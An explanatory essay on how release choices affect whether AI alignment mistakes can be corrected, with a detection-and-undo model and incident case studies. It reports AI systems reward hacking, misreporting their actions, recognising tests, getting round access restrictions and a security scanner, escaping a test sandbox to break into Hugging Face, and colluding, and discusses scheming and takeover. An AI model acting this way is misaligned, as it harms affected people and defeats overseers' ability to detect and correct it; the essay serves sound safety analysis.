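# Deployment reversibility: how release choices affect how many AI alignment mistakes can be corrected

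## What can and cannot be undone after an AI model is deployed

Deployment reversibility is the extent to which an AI developer can undo a model's release after finding a fault. Developers can often correct a model by releasing a new version, as ordinary software companies do. But people keep and act on the text a model writes, and the model may also move money or change records in other companies' systems. Some developers release the model as a file that anyone can download, which puts it beyond their control. How much a developer can correct later depends on choices it made before anyone noticed the fault, mainly who got access to the model and in what form.

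### How a model reaches its users

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, is a neural network made of many layers of simple, connected computing units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users.

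Next, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. It may show the model examples of good answers or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters, or tools that let it search the web or issue a payment. They serve it to users from a computer that holds the weights and calculates a reply to each request. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a contracted cloud company, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Products often use another firm's model, as when one company designs a customer-service chatbot that runs on a second company's general-purpose model.

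### Why a fault can pass every test

Engineers don't write a model's behaviour as a list of rules that they could check by reading, so the developer has to test the model and observe what it does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why this can mislead. The tests may cover too few of the ways people will use the model. Testers pick prompts because they are difficult or hostile, so the results reveal little about ordinary use. And models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

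Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the misbehaviour. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after release, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But it badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what the developer wanted). The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 sampled replies, and the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between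 the simulated environment and the real one.

At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 replies has about a 70% chance of containing no instances (0.999648^1,000 ≈ 0.70). A service that sends ten million replies a day would send about 3,500 instances daily.

Some faults arise only after a model has been tested. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, notes that a model interacts with other systems and organisations only after release, that some harms take time to develop, and that people keep improving a model once it is in use. In one of its scenarios, a company simply raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. Autonomous agents, programs in which a model pursues a goal through many steps, had stalled under the old limit but work under the new one, and people soon use them for political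 subversion and theft of trade secrets.

### Alignment mistakes and correctable mistakes

An alignment mistake is a tendency in a model's behaviour that its developer did not intend, such as exceeding its instructions or flattering users. One known cause of flattery is training on the approval of human raters. Approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so a model that learns from it sometimes learns to pander. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

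A person who uses a model to write malware is misusing it, even if the model does exactly what its developer built it to do. A company can deal with misuse, at least in part, by blocking the user, but an alignment mistake is in the model itself, so every copy of the model has it.

A mistake is correctable if someone notices it and can undo it before it causes irreparable harm. Noticing and undoing a mistake both take time, and harm accumulates in the meantime. This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because much of that work relies on trial and error. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it. This approach requires failures that people can survive and undo, and people disagree about whether the first serious failure of a much more capable model would be one of them.

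### An invented case

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a general-purpose model to handle customer service for online shops and lets it issue refunds. During fine-tuning, human raters tended to give higher marks to conversations that left the customer happy. The resulting model has an unintended habit: when a customer without a valid claim politely keeps asking, it sometimes approves the refund and records a plausible reason, such as damage in transit. The company's testers had tried only clearly valid and clearly invalid claims, and the model decided all of them correctly.

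After release, the model approves 40,000 refunds a week across the company's clients, of which 1.5% are improper, averaging $30 each. After six weeks, an accountant at one of the shops wonders why so many parcels are breaking. By then the model has approved 240,000 refunds, 3,600 of them improper, and the shops have lost $108,000.

A model that gives in to polite persistence is making an alignment mistake, whereas a customer who sent in a forged photograph of a broken vase would be committing misuse. The two can occur together. If word spreads on an internet forum that persistence works, people will exploit the model's habit on purpose, and blocking them will leave the habit in place.

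The story is plausible. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now sells customer-service agents that process refunds. The news site DigitalToday, citing CNBC, describes a service agent that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The account comes from Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, who attributed the problem to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not to a technical defect. It is second-hand and omits the company's name and the sums.

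### Four senses of undoing a release

Undoing a release can mean ending access to the model, recalling copies of it, reversing what it did or produced, or ending other people's dependence on it. The refund model requires all four.

Because the company hosts the model, it can end access quickly: an engineer can send incoming requests to an earlier version within hours, which is called a rollback. The company can also take milder measures. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, limiting its capabilities or features, banning particular uses, and shutting it down completely. For example, taking away the refund tool and passing refund requests to human staff would stop the losses while the model kept answering questions about delivery dates. Even this may be awkward in a large business. Operations experts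 told CNBC, according to DigitalToday, that stopping an AI system can mean halting several workflows at once.

Now suppose that one client, an online pharmacy with strict privacy rules, runs the model on its own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to what a model can do, notes that a developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else holds. The software company can ask the pharmacy to delete its copy, and a good contract will require the pharmacy to do so, but the company has to take the pharmacy's word that no backup survives. This process might take a couple of weeks. If the company had published the weights, it would not know who had copies to delete.

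Switching off a model doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as making payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, distinguishes an agent's own state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the state of the world it has acted on. Engineers can always roll back the agent's state by truncating its record, but they can only partly roll back the world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. A compensable action has an inverse operation that restores the outside system to its earlier condition. Sending an email is non-compensable because it can't be unsent. Issuing a refund is partially compensable, since the shop can charge the customer again, but this is a second transaction that needs a valid card and probably the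 customer's consent. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that when an agent triggers a payment by mistake, the controlling software can do little more than issue a compensating step.

Tools for this sort of repair are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Recovery can also add to the damage. When engineers restore an agent to a saved point, it may send a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, and the receiving server will treat it as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) documents this hazard from several recent studies. In the refund case, the customer would get the money twice.

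Before reversing 3,600 refunds, the company also has to find them among 240,000, all of which have plausible reasons. At five minutes each, a full review would take 20,000 hours, or ten people working for a year, and cost several times what the shops lost. The company will more likely pay the shops their $108,000 and leave the customers alone. This repairs the harm without reversing any refunds, but only because the harm was financial. An honest customer whom a shop wrongly accused of fraud during the clean-up is harder to compensate.

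Withdrawing a model also harms customers who have come to depend on it. Six weeks in, several shops have moved their refund clerks to other jobs, and one has rewritten its accounting software around the reason codes that the model files. Finding clerks and rewriting software can take months. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that a naive shutdown risks major disruption to the users and services that rely on a system, and lists ways of limiting that disruption among the unsolved problems. Dependence also slows the decision to end access. A manager who knows that forty shops will have nobody to handle refunds tomorrow has a reason to wait for better evidence, and the improper refunds continue in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to settle fallback options and the contractual right to restrict a model with their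 customers before anything goes wrong.

### Forms of deployment, from easiest to hardest to undo

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a spectrum of release options, from closed models that users reach over a network, through access for selected researchers, to fully open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the same range into seven levels. Both scales measure how much of the model outsiders receive. Reversibility also depends on how much people have built around the model, so the order below includes deep integration as a separate step.

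1. Internal use, or internal deployment. Only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. The company can end access by instructing its own people, and it knows whom to ask about what the model has done.
2. Limited partners. A few named organisations use the model, usually under contract. The developer can telephone every one of them, though it does not control their records.
3. Hosted public access. Anyone may sign up. The developer still holds the weights and can cut everybody off at once, but it cannot trace most of what the model wrote for people it has never met.
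4. Deep integration. Other companies' software calls the model with no person in between, and their staffing and procedures assume that it will be there tomorrow. The developer's switch works as well as before, but throwing it now stops other people's business.
5. Published weights. The developer has no switch.

This order is approximate, and evidence from actual releases qualifies it. It ranks the forms mostly by access to the model and copies of it, and the effects of a model's actions may not follow the same ranking. A model in internal use may have permission to change its developer's own code, and a mistake there could outlast any mistake by a public chatbot that only answers questions. A single partner that has rebuilt its claims department around a model may be harder to disconnect than a million casual users. The forms also overlap. The refund model was a hosted product for most of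 the shops, an integrated part of the business for several of them, and a file on the pharmacy's own machines.

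## Estimating how many mistakes a release plan leaves room to correct

A developer choosing between release plans can estimate three lengths of time for each fault it fears. D is the time from release until someone recognises the fault. U is the time it then takes to undo it. H is the time from release until the harm is beyond repair. A fault can be corrected if D + U is less than H.

In the refund case, D was the six weeks before an accountant wondered about the broken parcels. U ranged from a few hours for a rollback to months for the shops that had moved their clerks to other jobs. H varied too, because the company could repay a shop's losses at almost any time, but a customer wrongly accused of fraud may never come back. The developer therefore has to apply the test to each kind of harm separately.

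D is short when a fault is frequent and annoys people. A chatbot that gives wrong delivery dates will bring complaints within hours. Faults that please people, such as flattery or wrongly approved refunds, can run for a long time without a complaint. Rare faults also take longer to find, partly because a small trial may not contain a single instance. D includes the time it takes someone to accept that an odd dashboard reading means a fault.

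U depends on who holds the weights, whether engineers have an earlier version ready, and how many people must approve the change. It grows as customers build their work around the model. If the developer has published the weights, U is infinite.

H depends mostly on what the model can do and how often it does it. A model that only answers questions usually leaves more time than one that can delete files. A developer can lengthen H without knowing what the fault will be, for instance by capping the total refunds a model may approve in a week. Widening access tends to shorten H because harm builds up faster with more users. But it often shortens D as well, because more people can notice the fault.

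### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Nobody knows H in advance, so treat it as random, and suppose that on every day the fault runs there is the same chance of the harm passing the point of repair. If H averages m days, the chance that the harm is still repairable after t days is exp(−t/m). This gives

chance of correction = exp(−(D + U)/m)

Under one hypothetical plan, the developer hosts the model, notices a fault in four days and rolls the model back in one more. Under a second, the developer takes 40 days to notice the fault and 180 more to remove the model from a large organisation whose work depends on it. Under a third, the developer has published the weights.

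| D + U | H averages 30 days | H averages 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 85% | 99% |
| 220 days | under 0.1% | 55% |
| The undo never comes | 0 | 0 |

The five-day plan does well in both columns. The 220-day plan has about an even chance of correcting a mistake in time if the harm builds slowly, and almost none if it builds quickly. The zeros in the bottom row follow from the assumption that every fault eventually does irreparable harm. Many faults never do, and some, such as a published model writing bad poetry, don't need correcting.

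Assuming a constant daily chance of irreparable harm simplifies the calculation but is often inaccurate. Suppose half of all faults do irreparable harm at once, as when a model deletes a database that has no backup, and H averages 60 days for the other half. The overall average is still 30 days, but the chance of correcting a fault within five days is 46% (0.5 × exp(−5/60)), compared with 85% in the table. A developer that knows only the average can badly misjudge its margin, so it should first ask which harms would be immediate.

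### Noticing and stopping

Reversibility shortens U but not D. In the refund model, D is 42 days. If H averages 30 days and a rollback takes half a day, the chance of correction is 24%. An instant rollback would raise it to 25%. Noticing the fault within a week, with the same half-day rollback, would raise it to 78%.

OpenAI has recently published figures for both times. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, a system that authorises every request its research jobs make to a model and can refuse further requests from a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is a very small U for stopping the model, but stopping it doesn't undo the job's earlier actions. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before a person or a monitoring system gives the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second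 Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, and OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results.

Its evidence on D comes from two incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded set of monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have left plenty of time, but a replay is an easier test than live monitoring because the engineers already knew what had happened. In the second incident, in September, a model in training reached the open internet through a configuration error. Live monitors flagged it within 15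 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Both incidents breached a boundary, and a breach is a fairly definite thing for a monitor to look for. A habit of giving in to polite persistence crosses no boundary, and each instance looks like ordinary customer service.

### Runs of mistakes

A developer will make many mistakes over the life of its models, and it needs to know how many it can expect to correct before it meets one that it can't. Let q be the chance that any given mistake turns out to be beyond repair, and suppose that mistakes are independent. Call the expected number of corrections before the first irreparable mistake E. With probability q the first mistake is irreparable and the count is zero. Otherwise the developer makes one correction and is back where it started. So E = (1 − q)(1 + E), which gives

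E = (1 − q)/q

The developer can expect an average of 99 corrections if q is 1%, and 9 if q is 10%. Individual runs vary a lot. At 1%, there is an even chance that the first irreparable mistake comes within 69 mistakes.

The two formulas are linked because q is one minus the chance of correction. When H averages 365 days, a developer that needs five days to notice and undo a fault can expect about 72 corrections, and one that needs 220 days can expect about 1.2. As long as D + U is much shorter than H, E is roughly m/(D + U), so halving the time to correct a fault roughly doubles the number of faults a developer can expect to correct.

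Real mistakes aren't independent, because models from one developer share training data and methods, and the same staff look for faults with the same tools. Whatever hides one fault may hide the next. A developer may believe that q is 10% when it is 1% for developers with good monitoring and 19% for the rest. The first group can expect 99 corrections and the second about 4, and a developer may not find out which group it is in until the run ends.

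The value of q is also likely to rise as models become more capable, because they get wider permissions and can do more damage before anyone reacts. Suppose a developer makes ten mistakes with each of five generations of models. If q stays at 1%, the developer has about a 61% chance of correcting all fifty. If q starts at 1% and doubles with each generation, the chance falls to about 4%. A long record of correcting mistakes with weak models is therefore poor evidence that mistakes with strong ones can be corrected.

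### What counts as beyond repair

The formulas treat all irreparable harm alike, although most of it is small. A sent email, for example, can't be taken back, but few emails matter much. If a developer counts every such event, q is close to 1 and the calculation is useless, so the developer first has to decide how serious an irreparable harm must be to count.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause very large harms, defines a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools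 of 2021. It must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

An instantaneous harm has an H near zero, and an irremediable one has no U. Both fail the test however good the monitoring is, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. OpenAI requires them before it deploys a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and already during development for one that reaches "Critical". The three capabilities that met the criteria in 2025 were biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls the risk from self-improvement potentially irremediable because AI progress might become too fast for people to keep track of.

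OpenAI uses the criterion to identify dangerous capabilities, not to rate release plans. However, publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can require OpenAI to assess the model again. The framework doesn't cover alignment mistakes that do modest harm to many people, even if nobody can repair the harm. The wording may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

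### The first critical try

Some alignment researchers worry most about one kind of irreparable mistake, which they call failure on the "first critical try". They argue that a developer will at some point build an AI that could take control of the world from humans if it tried. From then on, people will be relying on the AI not to try. If they have misjudged it, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and train a better model.

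A step can be safe even if people couldn't learn from a failure. Drinking from a bottle of water is one example, because poison is so unlikely. Engineers also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as when they landed people on the Moon after years of practice in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. An irreversible AI release is frightening only if failure is fairly likely and practice on weaker AIs would teach too little. One reason practice might teach too little is that a model might behave well while people can still correct it and differently once they can't.

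People also disagree about whether such a moment has to come. It comes soonest if a single AI can gain enough power to win alone, and governments and companies may be able to prevent that by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist. But defending against one very capable AI may take other very capable AIs, which could then act together against the people relying on them. Humans could even lose control to many AIs that never cooperate, if enough of them seize power within a short time. In that case, the outcome depends on D + U. If D + U is a month and two agents break out of their developers' control, there is time to deal with the first before the second breaks out six months later, but not if the second breaks out three days later.

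Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for AIs that are roughly as capable as human experts. Developers would fine-tune a model and audit it at several points with many methods at once, including tools that examine its internal workings. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause in the training data and logs, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and look for the cause of any serious warning sign. As an early example, the essay mentions partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 that cheated on coding tasks, which the company partly fixed by adjusting the fine-tuning.

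The plan assumes that if a model is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique can probably reveal this before the harm occurs. In support, the essay reports that, as of April 2025, there were essentially no naturally occurring cases of a misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because misalignment that nobody has detected would not be among the known cases.

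The main objection to such plans is that training a model against the faults reviewers find can hide the faults that remain. Suppose the refund company discovers the improper refunds by looking for odd reasons in the records, then trains the model against every case its reviewers flag. The model might stop giving in to persistence, or it might keep giving in and learn to record reasons that reviewers don't flag. The company's figures would improve equally in both cases. The second outcome doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the training rewards whatever gets past the reviewers. D would then be infinite, and a fast rollback wouldn't help because the company would see no reason to use it.

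Repeated attempts can cause similar trouble even if no single round of training hides anything. Suppose a developer's audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, and fine-tuning attempts are independent. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer will need about two attempts on average, and a model that passes has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the developer will need about 17 attempts on average, and a model that passes has an 83% chance of being misaligned. A developer that needed many attempts should therefore trust a pass less, unless it understands what it fixed.

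*Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that with only two or three detection methods and bad luck, a handful of rounds of correction could be enough to produce a model that evades them. With excellent versions of every method, thousands of rounds might be plausible. The essay proposes that researchers who know all the audits try to build deliberately misaligned models that pass them. If they succeed, the audits need work, but if they fail, this proves little because a model can be misaligned in so many ways. The essay also expects both detection and alignment to become harder once models are well beyond human level.

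So the two sides disagree less than the slogans suggest about models at or below human level. For these models, they differ largely over how many independent ways of noticing a fault developers will actually build. The plan offers less for much stronger models, and its proponents hope that AI researchers will have helped to find something better by then.

### Waiting, and what it costs

A developer can also improve its odds by waiting for more information before it does anything irreversible. Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, when they were thinking about building on wilderness. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published it separately in 1974. They used the terms option value and quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

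Suppose publishing a model's weights now would bring a company benefits worth 10 in the first year. In later years it would bring benefits worth 100 with probability 80%, or harm worth 150 with probability 20%. Publishing now is then worth 10 + 80 − 30 = 60 on average. But if research over the coming year would show which case is true, the company can wait and publish only in the good case, which is worth 80 on average. A company that ignored what it would learn would value waiting at only 50, the average without the first year's benefits. The difference of 30 between these two values of waiting is the quasi-option value. Publishing now is still right if the first year's benefits exceed 30, which they might if the model were helping doctors. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility lowers the value of acting now without ruling it out.

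Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. With a 20% initial chance of harm, and half of the industries that adopt unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the potential harm grows with its capability, while a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefit. In the journal version,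 Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add the condition that the damages be large. The adoption times depend on guessed inputs, and the economists describe the uncertainty about such inputs as huge.

They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use, and that more use reveals it sooner. Suppose, in a two-period version with no discounting, that full adoption brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 30 per period. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 2. But if people can abandon the technology when the damage appears, the second period is worth 6 on average, so full adoption from the start is worth 4 overall. If they can't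 abandon it, the best choice is not to adopt it at all. With a 30% chance of damage, full adoption is worth 8 if people can abandon the technology. If they can't, the best plan is to adopt it a little over half as widely, which is worth only about 3.

Alignment mistakes fall somewhere between these two assumptions. OpenAI's simulated deployments predicted the direction of most changes without exposing any users, but the true rate of calculator hacking became clear only after release. Delay also has ordinary downsides for users and the developer's business. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety reviews slow releases and that it has held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

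Some faults will show up only when a model is used, but that isn't enough reason to give everyone the model at once. Fisher and Hanemann note that it justifies some use, and that how much depends on how quickly further use stops adding information. A company that hosts its model can stop the use once it has learned enough, and act on what it learned the same day. A company that has published the weights may learn just as much about the fault, but can apply the lesson only to its next model.

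## Using a model inside the company before release

A developer can give a model to its own staff first, to learn from its use while exposing very few people. Internal deployment differs from testing because the model does real work. Engineers ask it to write code or analyse data, and situations come up that nobody thought to put in a test.

Internal use looks like the easiest stage to undo. The company controls who uses the model and the machines it runs on, and no customer loses a service if an engineer switches it off, so U should be short. D may be short too, since people who build models are quick to spot odd behaviour.

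Several features of internal use make mistakes harder to correct. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often remove safeguards for internal use. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. The model may have permission to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, and each permission shortens H. An internal model also changes more often than a public one, because no customers need a stable version. Engineers can copy it and adapt each copy to a different job, so a company that wants to withdraw the model has to find all the copies.

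The internal use that needs the most care is helping to build the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If a company unknowingly used one in its own research, the model could gather resources and influence later models before anybody noticed. An ordinary fault can also reach later models, because code and training data a model wrote stay in use after the company withdraws the model.

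### What to settle before staff get access

The developer has to decide what to check, how much access to give, what to record and who may stop the model.

The checks should look for behaviour that would do damage inside the company, such as stealing weights, hiding actions or working around denied permissions. Stix and colleagues want companies to test for scheming before internal use begins and to extend their published safety policies to cover it. The tests are more informative if they run in the same tools that staff will use.

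Access covers both how many people can use the model and what the model is permitted to do, and the permissions usually matter more. Ten engineers whose model can alter live systems can cause more trouble than 500 whose model can only read documents. Stix and colleagues suggest tiers of access based on need, possibly with security clearance for the top tier.

The record should show every action the model took, which version took it and who requested it. Without such a record, a company can stop the model but can't find what it changed, a problem the refund company also had. The model must not be able to edit the record.

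Someone with the authority to stop the model needs to be on duty at all times, and must be able to do so without first persuading the team whose experiment the shutdown will ruin. Stix and colleagues propose an internal deployment team and an overseeing board to supervise these decisions and enforce the company's policies.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Early in 2026, training results suggested that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would be far more capable than its predecessors. The company later offered it only to selected partners because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic had usually let staff use a new model as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a snapshot, a saved copy from one point in training, was ready. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company first held a 24-hour review to reduce the risk of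 a misaligned model acting against it from inside its own systems.

During those 24 hours only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model edits files and runs commands. Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through invented scenarios, then repeated this while the model's internal signs of recognising a test were suppressed. The team checked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down, and they replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model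 to steal weights or cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed one combined recommendation before lifting the block, and staff got access on 24 February.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it, and it sometimes reported taking steps it had not taken.

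Anthropic discovered the worst behaviour only afterwards, while monitoring everyday use. It counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version was asked to end a single evaluation job and ended all similar jobs running across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another posted internal code on a public website against the wishes of the employee it was working for. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it. The company could rerun the evaluation jobs at some cost and take down the public code, but it couldn't be sure that nobody had copied the code.

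Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response. It says the final version is greatly improved but not entirely free of these tendencies. It also acknowledges that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed so much. The automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, which worried the company most. Restricting the model to a small group also limited the variety of work it was given. The short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. A tester needs about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. A thousand employees who each gave the model 50 tasks a day would take six days to reach that number, so a small group could not reach it in one day.

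The tests may also have missed problems because the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic's interpretability tools suggested that the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that evaluation before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. They argue for relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The Mythos evidence supports this, because monitoring the model in use revealed what the review had missed. Anthropic still intends to repeat the review, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the real tools. A day's delay is worthwhile if it catches a model that would readily steal its own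 weights.

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Staff trusted it with harder tasks, gave it more permissions and supervised it less. If a model makes half as many mistakes but each one is three times as likely to be irreversible, it will make 50% more irreversible mistakes on average.

### A pause at OpenAI, and an argument about patching

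OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

In one case, OpenAI's model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest rules asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its access to the outside world, then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had met the same restrictions and given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen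 it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it, including one from an Anthropic model. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't reverse it, even though the model had only been used internally.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its request and tried again, explaining to the user what it was doing. Each step could pass a safeguard that checked actions one at a time.

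OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. Engineers then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

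The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. It therefore favours iterative deployment, in which a developer starts with limited access, watches closely, pauses when something goes wrong and widens access after fixing it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour. He quotes an OpenAI employee who noted that the company had taken down a "well loved system" and slowed its own research. But Mowshowitz thinks the repair left the main problem in place. In his view, the model went around restrictions because it put completing the task ahead of its instructions, and he doubts that it had forgotten them. The new monitor catches such attempts but does not remove the tendency to make them. He argues that iterative deployment can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying fault, but that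 one who keeps patching "the marginal issue over and over" is "sitting on a time bomb". He raises the possibility that such a developer should abandon the training run and start again, since further correction might teach the model to hide its misalignment.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle this. It reports that improving a model on evaluations derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use, which suggests that training changed more than the monitor's score. But the replay results show how many bad actions the safeguards caught. To answer Mowshowitz, OpenAI would need to show that the model attempts fewer of them, including kinds it wasn't trained to avoid. The replay was also an easy test, like the one OpenAI ran on the records of the Hugging Face break-in.

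### When internal use reaches other people's systems

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence that its own agents were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another against OpenAI's intentions and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had not planned to release the model that carried out most of the attack.

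OpenAI took a long time to notice what its agents had done. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and repaired it, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack by an unknown party.

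So D was about eight weeks measured from the first signs, or nine days measured from the break-in. The people who handled the July incident had not seen the early signs, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI agrees that some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response.

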